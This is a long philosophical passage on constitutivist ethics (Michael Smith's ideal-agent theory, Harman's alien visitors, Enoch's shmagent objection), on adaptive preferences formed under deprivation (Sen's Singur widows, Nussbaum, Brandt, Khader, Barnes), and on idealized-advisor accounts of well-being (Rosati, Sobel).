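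Davis thinks less depends on circumstances. He argues that not interfering generally takes priority over helping, and he defends a stronger version on which we must never interfere but are required to help only sometimes. If someone wants to take drugs that will damage his ability to reason, stopping him would help him keep that ability but would interfere with his using it now. If an interest in people's future abilities could always justify interference, we could stop them from drinking alcohol or falling in love, and Davis thinks a theory with this result would not fit our moral beliefs well.

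Smith treats promise-keeping as a derived duty. In his 2013 example, a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema but then doesn't feel like going, so she turns up and he isn't there. He has led her to believe something false, so she spent the evening on a desire she had no chance of satisfying when she could have done something else. He has therefore interfered with both her knowledge and her ability to get what she wants. Smith similarly explains why lying, cheating and free-riding are wrong by appealing to the reasonable expectations that people create in one another.

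A change in the circumstances could therefore remove the duty without changing the basic reason. If the visitors could read one another's minds at any distance, the friend would know as soon as the young man changed his mind, and breaking the promise would deceive nobody. She might still have turned down another invitation because of the promise, so part of the duty would remain in some cases. The duty would apply in full between visitors and humans, who can't read minds.

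Smith thinks societies also need social rules, backed by sanctions, because the weights of the reasons are vague. A few people who know one another well can each commit to treating the reasons as having definite weights, but strangers can't do this because they don't know what the others have committed to. Smith holds that the rules should punish only acts that are already morally wrong, and only where someone may permissibly impose the punishment. Two societies could settle the vague cases differently, but neither could make it permissible to treat outsiders as Murder, Incorporated does.

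### The brutal apocalypse

The hardest test for the claim that basic reasons stay the same is a society where almost nobody responds to them. Smith's 2025 paper describes one that he says is common in science fiction but that philosophers rarely discuss. In a brutal apocalypse, the vast majority of people meet four conditions:

1. They aren't reliably disposed to do what they have most reason to do, because they don't care about morality.
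2. All their relationships are transactional, so they have no friends or lovers.
3. They have very little impulse control.
4. They can't change any of this by rational reflection.

Such a world could have rules, because one powerful person could make them up on a whim and terrorize others into enforcing them. To keep the example simple, Smith supposes there are no rules and asks what someone who doesn't meet the four conditions would have most reason to do.

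Smith's hunch is that she may have no decisive moral reason not to look for the few people who are like her. Once they become friends, they may often put their own projects, and their reasons to help one another, ahead of their reasons to help everyone else. It might even be a mistake for them not to. He says that she would still have moral obligations to the majority, but far fewer than she has to people in ordinary conditions.

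Hume thought a virtuous man among ruffians was permitted to consider only his own safety, because justice had become useless to him. Smith's survivor still has all three of her basic reasons, but she can lose an obligation when the balance between them changes, because Smith defines an obligation as an act that moral reasons decisively support.

It is less clear why the balance should change so much. Helping people who can't control their impulses may achieve little, which could weaken the reason to help them. But the reason not to interfere depends on what interference does to someone's abilities, and a loveless man with a bad temper can still know and want things. Many solitary animals seem to meet all four conditions, yet Smith includes animals among those we have reason not to interfere with. If meeting the conditions weakens someone's claims, it should weaken the animals' claims too.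 Smith could say that the brutal majority are dangerous, which would give the survivor strong reasons to protect herself and her friends, but danger isn't on his list.

According to Smith, people who already behave as if they lived in a brutal apocalypse act wrongly, because most people around them don't meet the conditions. But we can imagine a series of worlds leading from ours to the apocalypse, each only slightly different from the next. He says he does not know whether the ways our world already resembles the apocalypse justify giving some extra weight to friends and lovers.

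Harman's visitors don't live in a brutal apocalypse, and neither do we. They may love one another, keep their tempers and reflect as well as anybody, so the four conditions don't excuse an attack on us. We may defend ourselves, because Smith's reason not to interfere covers only activities that don't themselves interfere with others. That permission depends on what the visitors are doing, whereas Harman thought we could treat them as enemies because they are beyond the reach of our morality. If they ignored us and settled in Antarctica, Smith's theory would give us a reason to leave them in peace.

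### Missiles, peaches and other people

Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, objects to several steps of this argument. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, defends Smith against most of these objections. She isn't convinced that his theory succeeds, but she thinks it supports better replies than Bukoski allows.

One of Bukoski's objections is that Smith uses "ideal agent" in two senses. In Smith's early work, an ideal agent was fully rational, and her desires determined what the actual agent had reason to do. In the later work, she is an excellent specimen of the kind "agent". The two needn't be the same. An ideal burglar wants the alarm switched off, but nobody thinks his excellence as a burglar gives his desires any authority.

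Lindeman replies that the senses are linked. A fully rational agent needs true beliefs because without them she could be right about what is desirable only by luck. But someone who lacked the desire not to interfere with her own reasoning might ruin her ability to form true beliefs, and then she too could be right only by luck. So a fully rational agent needs that desire for the same reason she needs true beliefs. This argument is convincing for desires that protect the agent's own thinking, but it would cover a desire to protect other people's thinking only if her own thinking depended on theirs.

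Bukoski also asks why an ideal agent should have to preserve her abilities, since a good missile destroys itself on reaching its target. Lindeman answers that even a missile's heat-seeking system has to last until it has guided the missile there. An ability must last as long as it is needed, and an agent's abilities are always needed. She borrows a distinction from Kieran Setiya between activities that aim at an end point, such as telling a joke, and activities that don't, such as spending time with friends. Eating a peach satisfies the desire for that peach, but Lindeman thinks that we never finish caring for our families or being good neighbours, and that the function of agents is to realize desires like these.

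That fits most human lives, but it is less certain that it fits other possible agents. Visitors from outer space might want only one thing for its own sake, to carve a monument on the Moon, and intend to die out when it is done. Lindeman could say that an agent's function is to realize whatever desires she may have, and that she might acquire new ones. But if these visitors would never acquire new desires, their abilities seem closer to the missile's than to ours.

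Bukoski's other main objection is to Smith's step from oneself to others. Smith needs an agent's relation to other people to be relevantly like her relation to her future self, but an obvious difference is that her future self is her. Bukoski thinks that unless Smith can explain why this difference is irrelevant, he is either assuming the likeness without support or relying on the moral impartiality he set out to prove.

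Lindeman thinks Smith needs only two facts, not a general claim that the difference is irrelevant. An agent can affect other people's later beliefs and desires, as she can affect her own, and she depends on other people as she depends on her past self. She can therefore harm her own future abilities by harming someone whose help she will need. It isn't enough for her to care about herself and help others when she sees that it will benefit her, because she can't always predict whose help she will need. Lindeman adds that Smith's standard is extremely demanding, because it requires an ideal agent to have whatever she might need to stay ideal, however unlikely she is to need it. Since she could in principle come to depend on anyone, she must be concerned about everyone.

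On this defence, even the Martians would have to want us left alone, because one of them might conceivably need a human some day. But a human whom a Martian spares might also invent a weapon that can hurt Martians. Lindeman mentions this kind of problem in a note, saying that Smith has to explain why helping a person who later interferes with one's abilities doesn't count as undermining those abilities oneself. She suggests that he may cover it by requiring only what is in the agent's control. That would help with threats the Martian can't foresee, but an agent who can't tell future helpers from future enemies seems to have as much reason to be cautious as to be kind.

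Even if Lindeman's reply works, it shows only that wanting to help everyone helps an agent stay ideal, whereas we would usually want the visitors to spare us for our sake. Smith can say that an ideal agent wants to help others as an end in itself, whatever explains why she must have that desire. That seems right, but a Martian who doubted that she would ever need us could still think the explanation failed in her case.

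### Why be an agent?

David Enoch objected to the constitutivist strategy as a whole in 2006. A chess player has to try to checkmate her opponent, but this gives her a reason to do so only if she has a reason to play chess. Enoch argued that, similarly, the standards that belong to agency give us reasons only if we have a reason to be agents. He imagined a "shmagent", who is as much like an agent as possible but lacks the features that constitutivists consider essential. The visitors might reply to Smith that they are happy to be shmagents, since they can make plans and carry them out whether or not he calls that agency.

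Smith has a better answer to this than some other constitutivists, because on his view agents need the two abilities only to some degree, and only ideal agents must have the desires to help and not interfere. Just as a toaster that burns everything is still a toaster, visitors who know how to find Earth and want to conquer it are still agents, even if they call themselves something else.

But they can then ask why they should care about being good agents. Enoch (2020), in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, concludes that Smith's version of constitutivism remains vulnerable to this objection. Lindeman replies that Smith has to explain why all agents have certain reasons, not show that anyone must care about the function of agency. He can explain this with his separate theory that reasons depend on the desires of one's ideal counterpart. She quotes Enoch's complaint that someone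 who asks why we should care will not be satisfied with the answer "because this is what 'reason' means", but she doesn't see why Smith's answer is merely about words.

Enoch's question is also awkward for those who agree with Harman. They think the visitors have reason to do what they would want after correcting their mistakes, and one can ask why the visitors should care about that. A follower of Hume can at least say that the corrected desires come from what the visitors already want, but Smith can't say this about the desire to help human beings. In that respect, the idealized visitors on his view have less in common with the actual ones, and it is harder to see why the actual visitors should take their advice.

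Constitutivists hope that agency is nevertheless a special case. Kenneth Walden observes that he is made mostly of carbon but doesn't reason about what to do as a carbon-based life form. It isn't obvious that he must think of himself as a social creature when he deliberates either, so he can ask why he should care about being one. A thinking bee could ask the same about being a hive bee, which was the difficulty for Foot's appeal to a creature's life form. But nobody can deliberate without being an agent, and the visitors are deliberating when they ask why they should care. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025), by contrast, argues that constitutivism is a form of Aristotelianism, and that any good answer to Enoch would be available to Aristotelians too.

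Deliberating does commit the visitors to some standards, because they can't sensibly ask what to do while being indifferent to whether their beliefs are true or their plans will work. It is much less clear that asking what to do commits them to caring whether we can carry out our plans, so Enoch's objection leads back to the problem of getting from concern for one's own plans to concern for other people's.

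Even if Smith can defend that step, the visitors may not be to blame for attacking us. He holds that people are at fault for acting wrongly only if they could have recognized and responded to the arguments against it. Visitors who could follow his argument but didn't bother to would be at fault, while those whose minds could not respond to it would have an excuse, even though they had the same reason to spare us. Harman would say that this second group had no reason to spare us in the first place, but he and Smith would both fight them off without blaming them.

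## Preferences formed under deprivation

In 1944, the year after a famine killed millions of people in Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed health in Singur, a rural area near Calcutta (Lal and Seal 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen later compared what the widows and widowers had said about their own health. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, against 2.5 per cent of the widows. Sen found that 45.6 per cent of the widowers, but none of the widows, reported only "indifferent" health, which depends more on self-perception than definite illness does.

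These are raw percentages, and the two groups probably differed. Widowers could remarry much more easily than widows, so the men who were still single may have been older or frailer, though this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The famine doesn't explain it either, since the ratio of male to female deaths seems to have been about the same as in normal years (Sen 1987, *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*).

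The survey doesn't show whether the widows didn't notice that they were unwell, didn't think it worth mentioning, or thought it unwise to complain. Sen mentions reports that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of their health with diagnostic tests on the same individuals and found that the reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. But they also note that people's ratings of their overall health predict mortality fairly well, and the Singur question was about overall health.

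If Sen is right, the widows had too little concern for themselves, unlike Harman's visitors, who had no concern for other people. A theory that derives the widows' reasons from their desires may then imply that they had little reason to see a doctor.

### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He defined an adaptive preference as one that changes unconsciously in response to what is available, sparing the person the frustration of wanting what she can't have. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. Elster objected that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, and asked why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants had already shrunk to fit what people were allowed to have. Breakey, in *Adaptive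 Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defines the term more broadly, as any preference formed in response to circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling desires back to what is probable or at least possible.

The fox may still love sweet grapes and falsely believe that these are sour, like Williams's man with the bottle of petrol. A single taste would then correct his belief. Or he may have stopped caring for grapes, in which case tasting one might not change his preference.

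Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes both kinds of adaptation. In one Indian village, malnourished women without clean water did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unsanitary, because they had never known anything else. A government programme then taught them about health and about what they could ask for. They began to protest to the local government, demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They kept flies off their food and washed more often, and when asked what had changed most in their lives, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now." They had also become much more discontented, so anyone who measured their welfare by their satisfaction would have to conclude that the programme had harmed them.

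Jayamma, another of the women in the book, spent decades carrying bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala. Men at the kiln did lighter work for more money and could be promoted, while women could not. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. She worked alongside the men, so a lack of information about how the kiln treated them was probably not the only reason she accepted it.

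Sen notes that deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, without hope of improving their lives, resigned to fate, or convinced that the established order is legitimate. Full information would help someone who doesn't know that society could change, but not someone who is right to have no hope, and it may not help someone who knows all about the arrangement and thinks it right.

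### What she wants and what she can get

Society has taught the woman how much to want for herself, and it also determines what other people will do to her if she asks for more.

The India Forum's *Widowhood and its Associated Vulnerabilities in India* describes mourning norms that still restrict what widows may wear and eat, where they may go and what work they can find. Remarriage carries a heavy stigma, especially for young widows, and in many cases people have blamed widows for their husbands' deaths and abused them. A widow may have grown up believing that she ought to live like this, but her neighbours would still believe it even if she stopped.

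Sen offers a way to think about the cost of defiance. He describes a household as a mixture of cooperation and conflict. Its members all gain by living and working together, but they have opposed interests in how to divide what they produce. Economists call such a situation a bargaining problem, and the outcome depends partly on each person's breakdown position, meaning how well off he or she would be if cooperation failed. In John Nash's solution to the problem, the parties choose the division that makes the product of their gains over their breakdown positions as large as possible. Suppose that a wife and husband have 10 units of well-being to divide, that she gets *x*, and that their breakdown positions are *d₁* for her and *d₂* for him. They then choose the *x* that maximizes

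*(x − d₁)(10 − x − d₂)*,

which is

*x = (10 + d₁ − d₂) / 2.*

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Her situation | *d₁* | *d₂* | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both could manage equally well alone | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| She has no income or home of her own | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| He would also harm her for leaving | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| She finds paid work outside the home | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |

Nash proposed his bargaining solution as a fair one. Sen thinks it is plausible as a prediction but has little to do with justice, because it gives the weaker party less for being weaker.

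Suppose a philosopher idealizes a wife who has no income of her own, and her idealized self no longer believes that women deserve less and thinks she should have 5 units. If the actual wife insists on 5 and her husband throws her out, she will have nothing, and if he is violent she will be even worse off. On the advice model, her idealized self takes this into account, and may want her to accept 3 for now, look for paid work and ask for more once she has it. The squash player who cools off before he comes back to shake hands gets the same form of advice, but because of a fault of his own rather than what other people would wrongly do to him.

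So correcting a woman's desires does not excuse ignoring her circumstances. Her obedience also doesn't show that her desires need correcting, since a woman with good desires and nowhere to go might obey too.

There is some evidence that women's outside earnings improve their position. Sen reports that families differ more in how they treat boys and girls in the parts of India where women earn little outside the home, such as Punjab and Haryana, than in the south, where women earn more. There were 88 women for every 100 men in Punjab and 87 in Haryana, but 103 in Kerala. These states differ in many other ways, including women's education, so earnings can't be the whole explanation. But the figures show that a woman's chances of survival vary with the society around her, whatever she says about her health.

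Sen thinks bargaining also depends on how people perceive their interests and contributions. A woman who attaches little value to her own well-being will tend to get a worse deal, even if her breakdown position is no worse than anyone else's. A woman whose family doesn't notice her work will also tend to get a worse deal, and families tend to notice money more than hours of cooking or looking after children. A bad deal in one period then leads to less schooling and weaker skills, which worsen her breakdown position in the next.

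This makes it harder to decide whether an idealized self would want the woman to stay content. Sen grants that people avoid much frustration by limiting their desires to what seems possible. Railton asked what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, and a kind advisor might well want a woman with no prospects to go on enjoying small mercies. But if her modest wants are part of why she gets so little, contentment also harms her. The advisor might prefer her to know what she is owed, and to choose carefully when to say so. The women in Nussbaum's village began to press for clean water only after they lost their contentment.

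### Brandt's therapy

Richard Brandt gave the fullest account of how information might change such desires. His cognitive psychotherapy, described in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), requires a person to bring the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at times when they bear on what she wants. Nobody may try to influence her with praise, scolding, rewards or moral language. Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning, which holds that a desire formed by association weakens if the person keeps picturing its object without whatever first made it attractive. He classes desires that fade under this treatment as irrational.

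Brandt described four kinds of mistaken desire, including desires that depend on false beliefs, desires that generalize from untypical examples, and exaggerated desires that come from going without something early in life. For example, someone who was poor as a child may never feel that he has enough money. Adaptive preferences are the reverse of these exaggerated desires, because deprivation has left the person wanting too little.

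The remaining kind consists of desires that a culture produces artificially. Brandt meant desires that a person picks up from parents, teachers or others and could not have acquired by experiencing the thing itself. For example, a girl whose mother shows disgust whenever a woman eats before the men have finished might grow up with an aversion to eating first, although nothing about the food would have put her off. In Brandt's therapy, she would repeatedly picture herself eating while the meal was hot, without picturing her mother's face, and the aversion might fade.

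But eating first in that household does bring disgust or worse. If the girl had never seen her mother's reaction and had tried eating first, her family's anger would soon have taught her to avoid it. Brandt can distinguish an aversion to eating first from an aversion to being shouted at, and say that therapy would remove only the former. This distinction is right, and it fits the advice model well, because her idealized self could want her to eat last to avoid a beating without thinking it shameful to eat first. But after a lifetime of shouting, the two aversions are very hard to separate in practice.

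A more serious objection is that the desire might survive. Someone whose family and religion have taught her since infancy that women should want little may picture all the facts as vividly as anyone can and still want little. Brandt recognized this possibility and held that a desire that nothing could extinguish counts as rational, because facts and logic have already influenced it as much as they can. If Jayamma's acceptance of her wages were like this, he would have no criticism of it.

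He also can't simply add the information that women are men's equals. Thomas Hill's 1973 essay "Servility and Self-Respect" describes a deferential wife who always gives way to her husband, is happy to do so, and believes that this is a woman's proper role. Hill thought that she failed to understand or appreciate her own moral rights. A theorist who believes in such rights independently of idealized desires can agree. But if idealized desires are supposed to determine what people have reason to do, the idealized wife can't start out knowing that she has reason to stand up for herself.

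Brandt's therapy uses only the knowledge of a person's own day, so it could reinforce preferences formed under deprivation. Sen mentions a "nurtured view" that women are fragile and unsuitable for certain jobs. If the best science of a woman's day supported that view, the therapy might strengthen her preference for staying at home.

### Repairing the procedure

Some philosophers have looked for a further correction that would catch the desires Brandt misses. One possibility, suggested by Elster's complaint about autonomy, is to disqualify any desire that a person formed because her options were restricted. This would exclude the Singur widows' modest wants, but also many desires we would want to keep. A woman who fails to get into music school may come to love teaching, and people fall in love with those they happen to meet. If we disqualify Jayamma's acceptance of her wages, we also have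 to say what she would want instead, which requires knowing what sort of life she would have had without the restriction.

Enoch also charges theorists with rigging the procedure to get answers they already believe in. Sobel has a reasonable defence where the correction consists of information or experience. He points out that we can know very little about what a fully informed person would want, so a theorist who wanted to guarantee certain answers would be foolish to choose that procedure. The defence doesn't extend to a rule that deletes desires with an unfortunate history. A theorist who applied that rule to a widow's contentment, but not to a teacher's love of teaching, would seem to be choosing between them by their content.

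Sobel's rationale for idealizing supports letting the deprived woman experience the alternatives properly. In his ice cream example, the taster makes sure that toothpaste isn't affecting the first flavour. Guilt may similarly spoil the woman's first full meal. If the guilt is like the toothpaste, she should eat several more meals before we ask which alternative she prefers. But if she feels guilty because she believes she has taken more than her share, the guilt might be part of what eating well is like for her. Sobel wants the idealized agent to know what an option would really be like, but it is unclear whether that means what it would be like for the woman as she is now or for the woman she would become.

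Making a person's values more coherent might also change such preferences. Sen's rural woman cares about the welfare of her family, and she is part of that family. If she thinks her daughters should see a doctor when they are ill, she might come to ask why she shouldn't. This reasoning could persuade many people, but it works only if something in the woman's existing values supports the change. A woman who believed that mothers should always come last, and who was raising her daughters to come last when they become mothers, could be consistent.

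In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe develops a procedure from Adam Smith's work. People learn to see themselves as their judges see them, then notice that these judges may be misinformed or self-interested. Because they want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they imagine an impartial spectator instead. At the first stage, this spectator has corrected for misinformation and self-interest but may still share the society's prejudices. A slaveholder, for example, could be scrupulously fair to "all concerned" while counting only other slaveholders. At the second stage, the universal spectator considers everyone whom an action affects. Ben-Moshe argues that people can reach this standpoint from ordinary human psychology and use it to judge their own society's customs.

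This is promising for the widows, because a universal spectator would have to take them into account. Adam Smith mostly wanted the spectator to humble people's self-love by showing each person that he is "but one of the multitude, in no respect better than any other". Impartiality can also help a widow who thinks too little of herself, by showing her that she is no worse than anyone else.

Ben-Moshe distinguishes imagining how one would feel in another person's situation from imagining how that person feels in it, and says that the universal spectator can do the latter. The two will give similar results for most people, but may give completely different ones for the Singur widow. A well-fed spectator who imagines himself on her rations feels hungry and indignant, while one who succeeds in imagining being her may feel quite content. If he relies on her feelings, her adaptation affects his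 verdict, but if he relies on his own, he needs some reason to think that they are a better guide to her interests than hers are.

### An objective standard

Instead of measuring well-being by desires, Sen looks at a person's functionings and capabilities, meaning what she is able to do or be, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, or appearing in public without shame. An undernourished person is deprived even if she has never formed a view about her welfare. Sen calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women in the 1980s if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's, a shortfall that is no less alarming if people's desires have adapted to their circumstances.

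LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that many writers have cited adaptive preferences as a reason not to identify well-being with happiness. Sen's argument is about the happiness people feel and the desires they actually have. Someone who appeals to idealized desires can agree that both are poor guides, since that is why she idealizes. The argument is a problem for her only if some adaptive preferences survive idealization. The case of a woman who has all the facts and still wants little suggests that some might.

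An objective standard easily accounts for the widow's reason to see a doctor, since illness is bad for her whether or not any version of her would mind it. Foot gave the same answer about Williams's patient. But the standard has to cover more than health, and Sen acknowledges that functionings are diverse, have no common unit, and need evaluating. A widow may have to choose between a better diet in a city and the company of her village. The fact that both matter doesn't settle which she should choose, and it seems natural to let what she cares about play a large part in the answer. Sen also separates a person's well-being from her agency, which includes goals other than her own good. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat may be doing what she has most reason to do, even though her own well-being suffers.

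Michael Smith's 2025 argument about ideal agency offers a middle course. If every ideal agent wants to develop her own ability to know the world and get what she wants in it, a woman's idealized self would want her to be fed, healthy and able to read, however little she has learned to want. Hunger and illness damage those abilities. This desire comes from the idealization procedure, so no upbringing could remove it. Smith's theory is also easier to defend here than in the case of Harman's visitors, because the argument for protecting one's own abilities doesn't need the disputed step from oneself to other people. But it would not cover everything Sen cares about. Jayamma's low wages are unfair even if she earns enough to stay healthy and do what she wants, and her complaint would then need a basis other than damage to her agency.

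### Mistaking a life for a defect

All these corrections give outsiders a way to dismiss what people say about their own lives. Elizabeth Barnes raises this worry about disability in a 2009 article and in her book *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people say that they are happy and would not choose to be non-disabled. Non-disabled people often explain this away as sour grapes because they assume that anyone who couldn't walk or see would have to lower her expectations.

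Barnes argues that this explanation begs the question. We call a preference adaptive, in the critical sense, only if we already think that what the person prefers is worse. If disability is what Barnes calls a mere difference, which doesn't by itself make people worse off, there is nothing to explain away. She compares being disabled with being gay. A gay man in a hostile society has fewer options than his neighbours and may still say he is glad to be gay, and few people would now dismiss his gladness as an adaptation to having fewer options. Barnes accepts that disabled people suffer disadvantages, but she attributes many of these to how society treats disability rather than to disability itself.

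Her argument is strongest against tests based only on where a preference came from. The gay man, the contented wheelchair user and the Singur widow all formed their preferences with restricted options, so a rule that disqualified one of those preferences for that reason would disqualify them all. A test based on what people want after experiencing the alternatives does better. The women in Nussbaum's village learned what clean water was for and began to demand it. By contrast, some people who become disabled as adults, and who remember their earlier lives, say they would not go back. Others would go back at once, so the test doesn't prove that disability is always a mere difference, but it lets disabled people's testimony count as evidence on the question.

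Serene Khader also worries about condescension, but she wants to keep the concept of an adaptive preference. *Adaptive preferences* applies the term to people who perpetuate their own oppression and deprivation or content themselves with it. Khader argues against defining such preferences as failures of autonomy, because doing so encourages aid workers and governments to discount deprived people's own views. If a woman's choice isn't really hers, there seems little point in asking her about it. Khader would rather define adaptive preferences by their conflict with well-being, understood broadly enough to leave room for different cultures' ideas of a good life. Her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, adds that people form these preferences in bad conditions and would probably change them in better ones.

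She also points out that many apparent cases are bargains. A woman may accept a painful or degrading custom because it is the only way to marry, and marriage is the only way to get a home. She may dislike the custom as much as any outsider does. The wife in the table who accepts 3 units when her breakdown position is 0 has no defective desire. She needs an income, so a programme to raise her self-esteem would address the wrong problem.

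Khader's approach still requires someone to judge what well-being includes, and the broader she makes the notion, the fewer practices she can use it to condemn. A notion that lets cultures decide how much a widow should eat doesn't help the widow, but people in Singur could say that outsiders had imposed a stricter one. Khader can reply that cultures disagree much less about hunger than about marriage or religion, and that a programme can offer food without first settling those other questions. This reply seems right about nutrition and basic health care, where the Singur figures are most troubling.

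Her definition also suggests a way to find out what a particular widow wants. Suppose she has always eaten last, and then receives a pension and her own house, so that nobody can punish her for eating when she likes. If she starts to eat properly the same week, she had probably been bargaining all along. If she goes on eating last for years, her desire is harder to explain by her circumstances, and an idealized-desire theorist has to decide whether to defer to it. If she changes slowly, as she gets used to the house and to her neighbours' respect, it is hard to tell whether her new circumstances have revealed what she already wanted or given her a new desire.

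## One person and many possible upbringings

The Singur widow's upbringing may have harmed her by teaching her to want too little. But harmless upbringings also teach people to want different things. Suppose Marta's parents die when she is a baby, and she could go to an aunt in a convent, an uncle who trades in a port city, or a grandmother who travels with herders. All three are kind and have enough to eat. The uncle lives nearest, so Marta grows up in the city and learns to love bargaining, argument and new faces. In the convent she would have learned to love silence and prayer, and with the herders, to love animals and hate staying put.

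At thirty, Marta sells her share of the family business. She could start another one, enter the convent or join the herders. Under an idealized-desire theory, she should ask what her idealized self would want her to do, but the answer may depend on which upbringing that self has had.

Some effects of Marta's upbringing are easy to deal with. She can't ride and doesn't speak the herders' language, and any sensible advisor would treat these facts as part of her circumstances. Her love of bargaining and her impatience with silence are harder to deal with because they belong to her starting psychology.

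### Keeping one background, or none

The simplest answer is that Marta's idealized self keeps her city upbringing and gains information, as Lonnie-Plus kept Lonnie's attachments. She would be a trader who knows every fact about convents, including when the bell rings and how many nuns regret their vows, but she might still think of silence as only the absence of conversation. She would then not know what the convent is like for someone who loves it, and Sobel's whole reason for idealizing was to give people an accurate sense of their options.

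A theorist could instead remove every upbringing, so that none has an unfair advantage. Murphy (1999) compares doubts about full information with Michael Sandel's complaint that the choosers in Rawls's original position are too "unencumbered" by the contexts that make decisions possible. He quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations that idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Without any upbringing, Marta would not be biased towards trade, but she would also have very little basis for preferring anything else.

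The remaining possibility is to give her all the upbringings, so that she appreciates each life as someone who grew up in it would.

### Rosati's chameleon

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that no advisor could do this. Her paper opens with people choosing between a secular and a religious life, or between business and the arts. Each choice would turn them into somewhat different people, with different loves and hates, so it is unclear whose point of view they should use to compare the results.

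Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, explains the difficulty by contrast with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes. But someone deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or to stay stubbornly blind to them is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, and she needs the right sensibilities to appreciate either life. Applied to Marta, the argument goes roughly as follows:

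1. To compare the lives fairly, an advisor must fully appreciate each of them.
2. Fully appreciating a life requires traits that the life itself encourages.
3. A nun's traits conflict with a trader's and a herder's, so nobody can have them all at once.
4. An advisor who takes them up in turn still needs a lasting character of her own from which to compare the lives.
5. If that character is strong enough to prefer one life, it will prevent her from fully appreciating the others. If it is weak enough to let her appreciate them all, she will be a chameleon with no preference of her own.

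Rosati also doubts that Marta would have to listen to such an advisor. She holds that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults, and her advisor needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel. If the woman lacks empathy herself, the wishes of an empathetic advisor may not matter to her. Marta could similarly object that someone who has lived as a nun and a herder is "not really her". Shemmer (2011) quotes this phrase from Rosati in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*.

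Rosati doesn't rely entirely on that objection. Shemmer reports that Rosati would accept an advisor who isn't strictly the same person, as long as the advisor addresses the concerns that made someone seek a wider view. But becoming fully informed would change Marta so much that it might also give her traits she finds repugnant.

Shemmer imagines an advisor who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require, and who now wants his actual self to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual man to convert just because his advisor wants it, and proposes that an advisor should give only advice he could justify to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. This would protect Marta from an advisor who comes back from the convent with a strong faith and no way to explain it. However, Marta's upbringing also affects whom she has reason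 to trust. Growing up in the city has given her reason to trust her uncle's judgment, whereas in the convent she would have had reason to trust the abbess's.

Norlin is not convinced that an advisor who appreciates every life is impossible, because he thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. He also points out that her arguments apply to theories that require an advisor to know everything about the options, not to those that require her to know as much as she can. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers another of Rosati's complaints, that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. He treats a person's ideals as part of her motives. If Marta already wishes she were more patient, an advisor who has become patient need not seem like a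 stranger to her.

The fifth step is probably the weakest. A nun who leaves her convent at forty and joins her brother's firm can remember what she loved about prayer, even if it no longer moves her as it did, and she can compare the two lives without being a chameleon. Marta should take her comparison seriously, even though it is imperfect and nuns who leave aren't typical of those who stay.

### Living every life

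Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argues that the full-information approach is unworkable, focusing on how an advisor could gain the experience she needs. He claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to live another as she otherwise would have. Sobel later gave the example of a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what another would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

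Suppose Marta's idealized self lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. If she starts in the port, she enters the convent remembering ships and crowded taverns, and a vow of poverty is a sacrifice for her in a way it would not be for a girl who had lived there since infancy. She therefore learns what a convent is like for a former trader, when she needed to know what it is like for someone raised in one.

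To avoid this, she could forget everything before starting each life and recover all her memories at the end. crazy88 and a co-author describe two objections Sobel makes to this amnesia model. First, suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. When the memories return, Marta's idealized self will have some particular outlook, which may leave her no better at judging her years as a nun than the actual Marta is. Second, the process might drive her mad. A theorist could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone enough like Marta to speak for her would go mad, in which case no suitable advisor exists.

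Sobel also worries that Marta would have different idealized selves at twenty, thirty and sixty, whose advice might conflict, because a person's outlook changes with age even with a single upbringing. He worries too that an advisor who has known every kind of happiness might look at the actual Marta's one small life as we would look at our own after severe brain damage, and decide that she would be better off dead.

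Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, dismisses madness and contempt as human reactions that we should not attribute to an ideal judge. But Marta's idealized self is supposed to be a version of Marta, so this reply is weaker than it would be if the judge could be anyone. If we remove every human weakness that might make her idealized self break down, it becomes harder to answer Rosati's question of why Marta should care what that self says.

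Gwern's main reply is that Sobel demands a judge who never makes mistakes, which no moral theory can supply. Followers of any theory could come across a bomb that will explode if a computer program ever stops running, and no general method can tell them whether a program will stop. If we allow the judge some mistakes, we can also allow gaps in her experience. This seems right if Marta consults the advisor as a guide. It is less helpful if the advisor's desires are what make a life good for Marta, because there would then be no independent standard for those desires to approximate.

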